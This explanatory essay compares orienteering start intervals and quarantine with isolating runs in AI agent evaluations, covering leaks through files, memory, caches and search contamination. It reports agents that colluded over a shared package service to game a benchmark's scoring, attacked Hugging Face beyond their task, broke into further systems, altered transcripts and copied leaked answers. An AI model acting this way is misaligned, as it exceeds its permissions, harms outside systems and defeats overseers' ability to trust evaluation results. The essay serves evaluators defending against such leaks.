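Few of these runners blindly follow someone. According to the review, the usual case at the top level is two people of similar ability who both navigate and push each other along. This makes the ban on running together hard to enforce. The federation's rules commission wrote in 2009 that nobody can expect a runner to take a poor route just to get away from another. Some endurance sports have a clearer remedy. Triathlon, for example, may require a cyclist to drop back when a rival overtakes, but orienteering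 has no such rule.

### What following the winner is worth

Suppose a competitor starts one interval before the eventual winner, who catches her, and she then keeps up until the finish. They cross the line together, but her time started one interval earlier, so she is exactly one interval behind in the results. Her placing depends on how many others finish within one interval of the winner. Myrvold and colleagues calculated the average gaps at world championships up to 2008, measured in start intervals:

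| Race | 2nd place | 3rd place | 6th place | 10th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, women | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Sprint, men | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Middle distance, women | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| Middle distance, men | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.31 |
| Long distance, women | 0.59 | 1.30 | 2.26 | 3.67 |
| Long distance, men | 0.75 | 1.30 | 2.04 | 2.81 |

In the men's sprint, the tenth-placed runner is on average only 0.70 start intervals behind the winner. A runner who started one interval before the winner, was caught, and then followed the winner to the finish would be one interval slower, and so would place outside the top ten. A runner who did this in the women's sprint would come about seventh. Sprints are also short, so the winner has little time to catch the earlier starter.

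In the long distance, the third-placed runner finishes on average 1.30 start intervals behind the winner, so a runner who started one interval before the winner and then followed him home would take the bronze medal. Even a runner who started two intervals before the winner and did the same would come about sixth.

In seven of the eleven men's long-distance finals between 1993 and 2008, third place was more than two minutes behind first. In those races, a man who started two minutes before the winner could have won a medal by following him to the finish once caught. With a three-minute start interval, this would have been possible in four of the eleven. These are counts of opportunities rather than of medals won by following, since few runners can keep up with a world champion for long.

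According to the review's estimate, organisers would need an interval of seven to eight minutes to protect the whole top ten in the long distance. That would be impractical. In 2025, the men's starts lasted from 12:24 to 16:30 at three-minute intervals, and at seven and a half minutes they would have taken more than ten hours.

### Three minutes or two

Organisers first cut the long-distance interval at the world championships to two minutes in 1997. The IOF raised it to three minutes in 2010, as one of several changes meant to protect independent navigation. It then allowed the 2014 organisers in Italy to use two minutes for the long distance and one and a half for the middle distance. There were one and a half times as many runners as the year before because there were no qualification races, and the organisers also wanted to suit television.

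Lerjen analysed test races that the organisers held in the same region with these shorter intervals. In the middle-distance race, the ten best women approached an average of only 4 of the 20 controls alone. In the men's long-distance race, 8 of the top 12 were in packs before a set of forked loops meant to separate them, and 10 were afterwards.

The dispute resumed after the 2016 championships, which also used a two-minute start interval. Natalia Gemperle caught Judith Wyder, and they finished together, placing second and fourth. The largest group in the men's race included the runners who came first, third and fifth. Ida Bobach, the 2015 long-distance champion and chair of the commission that represents athletes, told the IOF that the commission's members wanted at least three minutes between starts and would rather spend longer in quarantine than have a less fair race.

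Jørn Sundby, who oversaw the championships for the IOF and worked on its television coverage, defended the two-minute interval. The broadcast already lasted four hours, the most he thought he could offer channels, and he expected a three-minute interval to stretch the competition day to eight or nine hours. The commentator Per Forsberg also preferred two minutes because it made the commentary more intense.

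Sundby argued that the terrain and the course often mattered more than the interval. He said the 2014 championships had few problems with two-minute intervals, while some races with three-minute intervals had major ones. The review's evidence on mistakes partly supports him, since a hard first section can produce packs at either interval. But on the same course with the same runners, fewer runners catch each other when the interval is longer.

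Göran Andersson, a former coach of several national teams, wanted to replace the interval start with a mass start and several forked rounds. Forsberg objected that cross-country skiing had tried mass starts, and that skiers often stayed in one big group for 49 kilometres before sprinting for the medals. Olav Lundanes, the winner in 2016, blamed the athletes' attitude as well as the courses, saying that too many athletes were content to win a medal by following someone.

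An earlier survey of national-team runners by Myrvold and colleagues supports both Bobach and Lundanes. The runners rated a longer interval as the fairest and most effective method of separating competitors, though some worried that the weather could change during a longer start. But more than 20% saw no need to remove the effects of running together from results. Many felt they had earned a good place in the start order, with strong runners around them, by doing well in qualification.

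The 2024 rules largely favour the athletes, but they let the organisers of a world championship cut the start interval to two minutes in the long distance and one and a half minutes in the middle distance if full live television coverage requires it.

The 2025 long-distance race had both a three-minute interval and live television. According to IOF's *World Orienteering Championships kick off in Finland on Tuesday* (2025), the first woman started at 10:54 and the first man at 12:24, but the broadcast ran only from 14:10 to 18:20. That was about as long as the broadcast Sundby had described in 2016. The best runners started last, so viewers could miss the first three hours and still see the contest for the medals.

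The finishing times in IOF's *WOC*, a report on the 2025 race, suggest how much the extra minute mattered. Kasper Fosser won the men's race by 2:57, with third place 3:40 behind him. A man who started one interval before Fosser and followed him to the finish would have won bronze with a three-minute interval and silver with a two-minute one. In the women's race, second place was 9 seconds behind Simona Aebersold and third place 2:25 behind. A woman who followed Aebersold in the same way would have come fourth with a three-minute interval and won bronze with a two-minute one.

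## Whether spacing model runs in time prevents leaks

Evaluators could easily space model runs in time, the obvious counterpart of a start interval, but this would not prevent most leaks. A start interval works because a runner can't help those behind her once she is out of sight, except through any tracks she leaves in the ground. Information from a model run usually reaches later runs through a file, a cache entry or a saved memory, which is just as readable after a week as after a minute.

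During the development of *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, an agent could not generate the synthetic data it needed, so it searched the disk for a folder with the right name. It found five that earlier runs had left behind and copied about 6 megabytes of precomputed results from one of them. Other agents had done the same computation from scratch. A longer gap between runs would not have prevented the leak, because the folders would still have been there. The developers solved the problem by isolating each run's workspace before they produced their final results.

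### How much overlap a launch gap leaves

The number of runs in progress at once is roughly the length of a run divided by the launch gap. Agents can work for much longer than orienteers run, so this number can far exceed the thirty or so competitors on a long-distance course. If an evaluator launches eight-hour runs one minute apart, 480 are in progress at once, and a three-minute gap still leaves 160.

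To avoid all overlap, the gap between starts must be at least as long as a run. The 480 runs would then take 160 days. The evaluator could finish in four days by spreading them over 40 machines, each completing 12 runs in a row. But runs on different machines would still overlap in time, so the machines must not share storage, accounts or a network. The evaluator would then rely on this separation to prevent leaks between machines, and on cleaning each machine to prevent leaks from one run to the next.

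### How traces build up

Suppose an evaluator runs the same item many times, one run after another, and never clears the storage. Each run has a probability *p* of leaving a usable solution trace. Run *k* has *k* − 1 runs before it, so the probability that it finds at least one trace is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1)

With *p* = 0.05, the probability that a run finds a trace is about 62% at run 20 and more than 99% at run 100. The formula does not depend on the length of the gap between runs. If the evaluator clears the storage after every run, the probability is zero. If the evaluator clears it only after every tenth run, about 20% of runs would still find a trace.

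The model assumes that runs leave traces independently, that traces never expire, and that every run finds whatever is there. The last assumption is often too pessimistic. If only one run in five looks for leftovers, the probability that run 100 finds any is about 20%. But a run that finds a solution may save another copy or improve the notes, so traces could build up faster than the formula predicts.

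Accumulation can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose the evaluator makes 50 runs with model A and then 50 with model B. Unaided, either model would solve the item 40% of the time, and any run that finds a trace succeeds. With *p* = 0.05, about 63% of A's runs find a trace, compared with 97% of B's. Model A therefore scores about 78% and model B about 98%, although they are equally good. Putting all 100 runs in random order, like the draw for start times in orienteering, would give both models an expected score of about 88%, which is fairer but still more than double their unaided rate.

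### Waiting and resetting

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) examined what happens when one run's actions take effect after that run has ended, in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* They replayed fixed sequences of tool calls without an AI model, so any differences came from the test setup. In each pair of runs, run A sent a service a value to store, and the service stored it after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run B started with a fresh copy of its task but used the same service.

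Run A changed run B's result in 150 of 200 pairs, including every pair with a delay above zero. When the two runs stored their values under separate names, A changed B's result in none of 200 pairs. A also had no effect on B's result when the test software waited for A's operation to finish, then restored the service and checked it before starting B. In this experiment the leftover value made B fail, so shared storage can lower scores as well as raise them.

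When there was no delay, A's value was in place before B began, and B's normal start-up procedure overwrote it. A longer gap between the runs would probably have protected B in the other pairs too, but only because the start-up procedure reset that value. Without a reset, a delayed operation can finish during the gap, and its result will still be there when the next run starts.

Resetting too early can also fail, because a delayed operation may put the old data back. The evaluator should end the run, confirm that its pending operations have finished or been cancelled, reset the environment, and check the reset before starting the next run. How long this takes depends on the software, so waiting a fixed time is less reliable than checking.

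### Three schedules compared

The schedule determines which runs can help each other through a shared store. The table compares a store that nobody clears with one where the evaluator deletes each run's files as soon as the run ends.

| Schedule | Store never cleared | Each run's files deleted when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Any run can help any other that is still working | Runs can help each other while both are working |
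| Staggered, with overlap | Earlier runs can help all later ones, and overlapping runs can help each other | Overlapping runs can help each other and pass on what they learned |
| One after another | Earlier runs can help all later ones | No leaks |

When runs overlap, deleting each run's files when it ends doesn't prevent leaks. Suppose run 1 finds a solution and run 2 copies it. The evaluator deletes run 1's files when run 1 ends, but run 2 still has its copy and can pass it to run 3, even if run 3 started after run 1 ended. A solution could pass through hundreds of runs this way. Giving every run its own empty store prevents these leaks however the runs are scheduled.

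If runs must share a store, staggering them can be worse than starting them all together. Suppose one eight-hour run writes the solution to the store after six hours. If all the runs started together, the others have two hours left to use it, but in a staggered start, a run launched at that moment has it for the full eight hours. If the evaluator launches 1,000 runs one minute apart, the last 520 begin after the first has finished, so they could start with a complete solution.

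A mass start is a bad way to make orienteers navigate alone, because they can all see each other. When AI runs share a disk, starting them all at once at least means that none begins with another run's finished work. But it also gives agents the most opportunity to cooperate. If they can exchange messages, hundreds of them could divide up a search that each was supposed to do alone.

### What evaluation software keeps between runs

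Some coding agents write notes for their own later use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this by default. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, all sessions in the same code repository on one machine share a folder of notes. Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the folder's index into every new session. It eventually deletes old session transcripts, but the notes stay until a person or Claude edits or deletes them.

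Claude is meant to leave debugging fixes and other things it can work out from the code out of its notes, so a note is less likely to contain the solution. But it may record where to find useful information outside the project, which could help a later run. An evaluator can turn off note-taking with a setting, or use a fresh machine for each run, since the notes do not move between machines.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar memory feature that is off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* describes separate settings for creating memories and for using them in later sessions. An evaluator should check that both are off. When the feature is on, Codex saves memories only after a session has been idle for some time, so a longer gap between runs makes a leak more likely.

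Developers who build their own agents can also give Claude a memory tool. Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains that the company's system automatically instructs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. A run will probably find whatever is there, so the assumption that every run finds earlier traces is realistic in this case. The developer controls where the files are stored and can reset the memory by supplying a new, empty directory.

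A benchmark that measures how agents use memory has to leave memory on. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests software agents over several sessions, creates a separate memory for each combination of model, random seed, test condition, run and code repository. An agent can then remember its own earlier sessions without reading another run's notes.

Containers are a common kind of sandbox. A reused container can keep files, installed software and programs still running in the background from an earlier run. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, creates a temporary container for each evaluation instance. The container's contents last across a task's sessions but do not reach other tasks.

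Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also gives each item its own sandbox. But AISI's *Sandboxing* lists a "local" option that uses the ordinary file system without a sandbox. An evaluator who chooses it has to find and delete leftover files by hand.

AISI's Inspect software can also save an agent's progress in case the evaluation crashes. On a retry, it restores the saved state and selected files in a fresh container. This is harmless if the evaluator counts the interrupted attempt and the retry as one run. If the retry is meant to be a new attempt, the evaluator should start it without the saved progress.

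Cached responses cause a different problem. When Inspect's response cache is on, it can return a stored answer instead of calling the model again. AISI's *Caching* explains that this happens only if the model, the full message history, the settings, the tools and the repeat number all match. Because the repeat number must match, ten repeats within one evaluation normally produce ten new answers. If the evaluator turns off the repeat-number check, all ten may be copies of one answer and count as only one piece of evidence. Rerunning the whole evaluation with the cache on can also return the old answers.

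These entries expire after a week by default, so this is one of the rare cases where waiting helps. But a single command clears the cache immediately. *Response Cache*, the documentation for another evaluation tool, recommends deleting the model's cache folder to force a fresh evaluation.

Prompt caching by a model's provider is much less of a concern. The provider reuses its processing of the beginning of a prompt to make later requests faster and cheaper, but the model still generates a new answer. Evaluators can therefore keep caches that only save computation, but should look more closely at any cache that one run can write to and another can read. A collection of software packages is safe if the evaluator fills it in advance and gives agents read-only access. If agents can add files, one could leave a solution there.

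Runs can also be connected through working folders and websites. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 evaluation set-ups with publicly available code. In SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, two attempts at the same item could share a scoring folder, and one could overwrite the other's files. Some set-ups for WebArena, which tests agents on copies of real websites, used the same accounts and databases for several runs. An agent could leave information on a site for another agent that starts long after the first has finished. To remove that information, the evaluator needs to restore the site's database, because opening a new browser window leaves the database unchanged.

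Logs are especially revealing because they may contain a complete attempt and its score. Evaluators need them to check results, so deleting them after each run is rarely practical. *DreamBench-SWE* keeps its logs and reference solutions outside the agent's container.

Published descriptions of benchmarks often leave out some of these details. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed ten benchmarks and found that eight clearly described what was reset or deliberately kept. Only three gave clear evidence that their runs could count as separate, and none fully explained how unfinished operations were handled. The sample was small and hand-picked, only one person reviewed it, and some benchmarks may have safeguards that their public documents do not mention.

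### What spacing is good for

Running agents strictly one after another prevents live communication between them. Wu and colleagues showed that such communication is possible in mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent whose default settings put separate containers on the same network. They started a small service in one container and read data from it in another, even though the containers had no shared folder. They supplied the network address themselves, so the test did not show that agents would discover the connection on their own.

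Shutting down the first container before starting the second would have closed this channel, but it would not stop an agent from leaving material on the internet. In 2026, agents in an AISI test found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models build other AI agents, combines timing with a shutdown to protect its test data. The agent first builds its product in an environment that contains none of the records used for scoring. The evaluation software then stops the agent's container before starting the environment that holds the full data, so the agent is no longer running when the test data appear and cannot read them.

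Spacing also reduces competition for memory and processing power. When Anthropic varied the memory available to agents on 227 SWE-bench problems, scores rose steadily with more memory and were 1.54 percentage points higher at five times the baseline amount. Runs that compete for memory on a crowded machine might therefore score slightly lower for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Launching an eight-hour run every 16 minutes would keep about 30 in progress at once and complete 480 in under six days. Capping the number of simultaneous runs and guaranteeing each a fixed amount of memory would address competition for resources more directly.

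Perhaps the best reason to space runs is to inspect the early ones before launching the rest. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts from many runs to check that the scoring works, and these transcripts can also reveal an agent searching old folders. *ResearchGym* reports finding its leftover folders during early testing, in time to protect the final results. A gap of a few minutes is too short for this, so the evaluator needs to hold back the remaining runs until somebody has read the first batch.

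A small first batch can easily miss a problem. If 5% of runs leave a usable trace, ten runs have only a 40% chance of including one that does, and the evaluator would need 59 runs to raise the chance to 95%. Evaluators are more likely to catch a leak if they plant a harmless marked file in the first run and check whether the next run can read it, because this tests the channel without waiting for an agent to use it.

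## Quarantine for competitors and sandboxes for model runs

A start interval cannot stop a finisher from walking back to the start and describing the course to someone who hasn't run yet. For the men's sprint final at the 2026 world championships in Genoa, the organisers planned to start 45 runners at 90-second intervals, with a winning time of about 14 minutes. If the first starter ran that time, 35 of his rivals would still be waiting when he finished, including the favourites, who start last. Quarantine keeps waiting competitors away from anyone who has seen the course.

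### Who may be where, and when

The International Orienteering Federation's 2024 rules let the organiser set up one or more quarantine zones (22.16). Nobody inside, except officials authorised by the organiser, may communicate with the outside world. Competitors and team officials must be inside by a time the organiser sets, and the organiser may turn latecomers away. The organiser must provide toilets, refreshments and shelter.

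From entering the quarantine zone until they finish, competitors may not carry any device that can send or receive information, unless the organiser approves it (21.4, 21.5). At major championships, competitors normally get at least 30 minutes to warm up undisturbed, in an area closed to those who have already started (22.3). A competitor who has finished must hand in her map if the organiser requires it (23.4) and may not go back into the terrain without permission (26.9). One who gives up must report to the finish immediately, hand in her map and must not help anyone still running.

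The first start sets the deadline for everyone to enter quarantine, because from then on somebody outside the zone has seen the course. In the timetable in the Italian Orienteering Federation's *Sprint World Orienteering Championships, 2026 Bulletin 4* (2026), quarantine for the morning's qualification race closed at 8:30, half an hour before the first start. The arena, where the race finished, opened to teams at the same time, so nobody could look around there and then join the waiting competitors. For the final, quarantine closed at 13:00 and the first man was due to start at 14:05. The women also had to check in by 13:00, although their first start was at 15:27. With 45 women starting 90 seconds apart, the last would wait more than three and a half hours.

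Outside the zone, the Genoa organisers did little to keep the course secret once the race had begun. They normally let finishers keep their maps. Every runner carried a GPS unit for a live online broadcast, and television coverage of the final was due to begin five minutes after the first start. Fairness therefore depended on keeping information about the course from the people inside the zone. Competitors and team officials could leave at any time but could not return, and a coach who had been to the finish could not go to the quarantine zone or the start. Tents had to stay open so that others could see in, and competitors could not take any electronic device except a watch into the toilets.

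The knock-out sprint, in which athletes run up to three short races in an afternoon, required a second zone. After their quarter-final, athletes went there, away from those still waiting to run. Officials escorted the qualifiers back to the first zone only after all the quarter-finals were over.

### Penalties without proof of a leak

At the 2003 world championships in Switzerland, competitors in the long-distance qualification race had to sign in at 9:30 and then enter quarantine. Valentin Novikov of Russia arrived on time but left the quarantine zone because of a digestive upset and did not sign back in until 10:00. The jury disqualified him and unanimously rejected his team's protest, according to OL WM 2003's *Disqualification of Valentin Novikov (RUS)* (2003). The jury based its published decision solely on the breach of quarantine and did not find that he had learned anything about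 the course.

The jury was more lenient with Gunilla Svärd of Sweden, who crossed the sprint finish line and then went back to punch the last control. This broke rule 26.9, but o-l.ch's *Gunilla Svärd (SWE) remains on the fifth position* reports that the jury restored her placing because she had gained no advantage. She had already run the course, whereas it was hard to establish what Novikov had seen or heard outside the zone.

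Evaluators could treat model runs the same way. If a run leaves its sandbox before submitting an answer, the evaluator can discard the result without having to show what information it obtained. A run that leaves after submitting its answer can no longer improve its own score, but it may leave behind information that other runs can use.

### Closing the channels around a run

Quarantine only has to keep information about the course from reaching competitors, who have none to give. A sandbox has to block information in both directions, because a run working on an item can receive information about it and pass it on. The table lists the main ways to separate runs, the channels each one closes, and what can still get through.

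| Measure | Channel closed | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh environment for each run | Files, notes and background programs from an earlier run | Anything stored outside the environment |
| No storage that one run can write to and another can read | Messages and files passed between runs | Direct network connections |
| Restricted network access | The open web and connections to neighbouring sandboxes | Material on any service that the runs may still use |
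| Separate credentials for each run | Material left in a shared account | Messages on services that need no login |
| Answers and scoring program held elsewhere | Copying the answer or changing the score from inside the sandbox | Answers that an agent can work out from public material |

Each of these measures can be bypassed, so an evaluator needs to combine them. Credentials, the logins and keys that give access to a service, should carry only the permissions the item requires and should expire when the run ends. Giving each run its own credentials also lets the evaluator trace a request to the run that made it, which is hard when hundreds of runs share one login.

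### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. To prove success, an agent has to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

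The sandboxes had several of the right features. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, and the company controlled network access separately. Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service instead of public software sites. Many runs shared a login for this service, and the service did not separate its users' activity, so agents could see signs of one another's work there and leave messages.

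The first known message dates from May, when an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. In early July, heavy traffic from agents took the service down. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, stopped giving new runs the shared login and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began on the evening of 7 July. Within about 20 hours, agents were communicating through the rebuilt service, using only the access they needed to install packages.

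The main message board started later that night, after an agent concluded that its item was impossible and asked for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

Agents that discovered others with the same item formed teams to solve it or to cheat on it. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same item as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. In its recorded reasoning, the newcomer noted that it could skip an inspection the founder had already done. It later directed work by hundreds of other agents. It would be wrong to count these two runs as separate attempts at the item, because the second continued the work of the first.

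Most of the larger projects aimed to deceive the scoring program. Within hours, the agents had worked out from public material how the benchmark generates its secret strings, so keeping the answers elsewhere no longer kept them secret. But the agents had also read the benchmark's published description and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the string. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined it, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

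OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check. An agent could have submitted the string on the first day, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the attack did not improve scores. But any agent that submitted one of the shared strings would have passed an item it had not solved. Wijk and colleagues did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions, so the effect on the benchmark's results is unclear.

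The size of the evaluation made a leak more likely. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering how to leave a message that others will notice. The chance that at least one run does so is about 1% in a batch of 100 and about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰) in a batch of 20,000. The other runs then only have to find the message, which is much easier than inventing the method.

### How much the investigators could see

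Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which together covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's systems. The investigators could not run the model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

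The volume of text was a more serious limitation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. These readers made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Agents had also altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

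The broad counts are probably reliable. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Explanations of why a particular agent acted as it did are less certain. OpenAI's account matches on the main events, but it is partly based on this investigation, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

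### The service that every run needed

OpenAI's isolation failed at a service that the agents needed for their work. A read-only collection of packages would avoid this weakness. Toilets are a similar weak point in quarantine, because the organiser must provide them but cannot supervise them without invading competitors' privacy. The Genoa organisers therefore banned electronic devices there.

If a service that fetches new packages on request records those requests where other users can see them, an agent can send information just by requesting a package, even though the service may look read-only. A fixed collection of packages avoids this problem but may lack one that an agent legitimately needs. The agent could then fail an item because of the evaluator's poor planning, so the evaluator should first check that the reference solution works with the packages supplied.

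Removing the shared login was sensible but not enough, because agents could still write to the rebuilt service without a login. OpenAI has since announced more isolated sandboxes and tighter restrictions on internet access.

### Impossible items and no way to retire

Officials check the controls on an orienteering course beforehand, so the course always has a solution, but ExploitGym's items had no such guarantee. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be used. OpenAI found 198 items, out of 898, that none of its models had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the items that agents discussed on the message board.

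Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents with hard items also tend to work longer, which gives them more time to come across a message board. Either way, stuck agents had the most reason to look for outside help.

A stuck orienteer can retire, and at the world championships a sprinter who takes more than 50 minutes gets no placing. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. Evaluators could let an agent report that an item is impossible, and give credit when the report is correct. To discourage agents from giving up too easily, evaluators could include both items known to be solvable and items known to be impossible, and measure how often the agent tells them apart. A tighter time limit would also help, but the benchmark would then be worse at measuring what a model can do with sustained effort.

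### Why the agents helped each other

An orienteer who tells a rival about the course may lose a place to her, so most have a reason to keep quiet. But AI evaluators usually score each run separately, so an agent loses nothing when another succeeds. An agent with an impossible item had even less reason to hold back, since it could not expect to pass legitimately.

Some agents went further and volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs but would show the others something about the scoring. Long-running agents looked for volunteers with little budget left. However, one agent that had proposed a kind of experiment and prepared to run it withdrew after deciding that the risk to its own item was too great.

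OpenAI suspects that this behaviour came from training in which it had deliberately taught models to work together. When it monitored a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that unauthorised communication became more common as the run progressed. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because agents may also have learned during training that contact with others was useful. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

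Orienteering organisers separate runners from the same country in the start order so that they are less likely to help each other. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, so they were more like one large national team than a field of rivals. Using several models would be a weak safeguard, since agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

An evaluator could make agents rivals by telling them that only the best run will count. This would give them a reason to withhold information, but also to sabotage one another. They might still cooperate, as rival orienteers do when they run in packs because it benefits them all, and as some agents on the message board did when they traded favours.

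### Testing isolation from inside

A sandbox's description records what the evaluator intended, which may differ from what the software does. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models in some cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected those tests to the internet. The models broke into real systems as a result.

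Before launching a batch, the evaluator should start two runs with exactly the same settings as the batch. They should try to reach an outside website from the first run, contact the second, and write to every service that both can use. They should then check from the second run whether anything got through. The evaluator needs to repeat these tests after every repair, as the quick return of OpenAI's message board showed. Asking a capable agent to find a way to pass a message is also worthwhile, because a person with a checklist will test only the channels they have thought of.

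Even a good test before launch cannot match days of effort by thousands of agents, so evaluators have to watch the shared services during the evaluation and decide beforehand what would make them stop it. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. The orienteering jury that disqualified Novikov had a simpler decision, because leaving the quarantine zone broke the rules whether or not he learned anything outside it. Evaluators can set an equally clear rule that the whole batch is halted at the first confirmed message between runs.

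## Traces left in the terrain and on the open web

Quarantine can keep a late starter from hearing about the course before she starts, but she still runs through terrain that dozens of earlier competitors have crossed. Footprints and flattened grass may show her where they went, and a longer start interval does not remove these tracks. Evaluators face a similar problem when AI models can search the web, because later runs can find material that other people and earlier runs have left there.

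### Tracks in the forest

Tracks are clearest near the controls, where they help later runners most. BAOC, an orienteering club in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports that the heaviest disturbance away from trails is in these areas, where a competitor will notice footprints or trampled grass left by earlier runners. *Environmental Impact of an O Event* (2017), an Australian study of control sites, also found that runners had generally flattened any grass there. Between controls, runners who take similar lines can wear new trails, according to *Environmental Effects of Orienteering Competitions*, a post on a university-hosted blog. Fresh snow would be worse, since even one runner would leave a clear line to the flag.

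A track can show the way and also make the ground faster to run on. Myrvold and colleagues list minimal influence from the vegetation among the requirements for a fair race. One runner they surveyed suggested that it could be better to run the parts of a course with undergrowth late, presumably because others will have trodden it down. The review does not measure how much time tracks save, and no other study seems to have done so. The effect would be difficult to measure because the best runners usually start last and would be faster even on untouched ground.

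Tracks are also unreliable guides. They show where most people went, including those who went wrong, and may lead to a control on somebody else's course.

Planners limit trampling mainly to protect plants. The Australian study found that about a hundred runners could pass through a control with only minimal to minor impact, while major impact occurred only with more than 300. It recommends capping the number of runners per control in conservation areas. Such a cap would do little for fairness, because runners can leave a visible track in grass long before the damage is serious. Placing controls on rock or other hard ground would hide tracks better.

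### Why a model that searches the web cannot be quarantined

An evaluator can cut a run off from the internet when the item is a mathematics problem, but not when it tests whether a model can find an obscure fact online, because there would be nothing left to measure. The web is then the equivalent of the orienteering terrain, and each run has to search it with whatever others have left there still in place.

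*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines search-time contamination as a search that returns clues to a question's answer because the source derives from the benchmark itself. A copy of the benchmark's answer list counts, but an independently written article on the same subject does not.

CAISI uses a broader term, "solution contamination", for any case where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution. The term also covers answers left in the task files, such as a Cybench solution string that agents found in a configuration file during one of the centre's own evaluations. To decide what is improper, CAISI asks whether the information would be available in the real situation the evaluation imitates. A research assistant could find an old newspaper article for a client, but would not normally find an answer key to the client's question.

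### How often models find the answers

Han and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI tested three web-searching agents from the search company Perplexity in mid-2025. They used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-level questions; SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name.

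The headline figure of about 3% is closest to the result on HLE, where the rate was 3.4% for all three agents. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 2% and 4% on GPQA. The makers of HLE and GPQA restrict access to the official copies on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open ones. In some logs, an agent noted that it had found the dataset, then replaced its own answer with the listed one.

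This crude count misses copies on other websites, and for HLE it matches only the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". An address among an agent's sources also does not prove that the agent read the answer.

Han and colleagues reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked to see whether the copies had helped, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is better evidence than a comparison between contaminated and clean questions, which may differ in difficulty. If the fall was 15 percentage points, the leak added about half a point (0.034 × 15) to an agent's overall HLE score. That could change the ranking of agents with close scores, but it is much less than the 2.2-point gap between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

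Perplexity's most thorough agent scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. Some of the remaining gain presumably came from legitimate research, and some came from leaks on other sites. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower when the researchers limited search to pages from before each benchmark's release, so later pages seem to have helped. But the date filter relied on information that some pages lack, and later pages can also contain legitimate new knowledge.

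These rates may not apply to other agents. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond Hugging Face and separates leaks into three grades. In "benchmark metadata leakage", the search results include a web address associated with the benchmark or exam material. In "question-context leakage", the agent retrieves the question's wording or source passage without the answer. In "explicit answer leakage", it retrieves both the question and the answer.

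They tested six medical benchmarks, mainly with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records every search and page. They used another AI model to check whether the retrieved text contained the answer. In a hand-checked sample, this model produced no false positives but missed about a sixth of the cases where the answer was present, so the counts of answers found are probably slightly low.

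| Benchmark | Questions | Answers found online | Share | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
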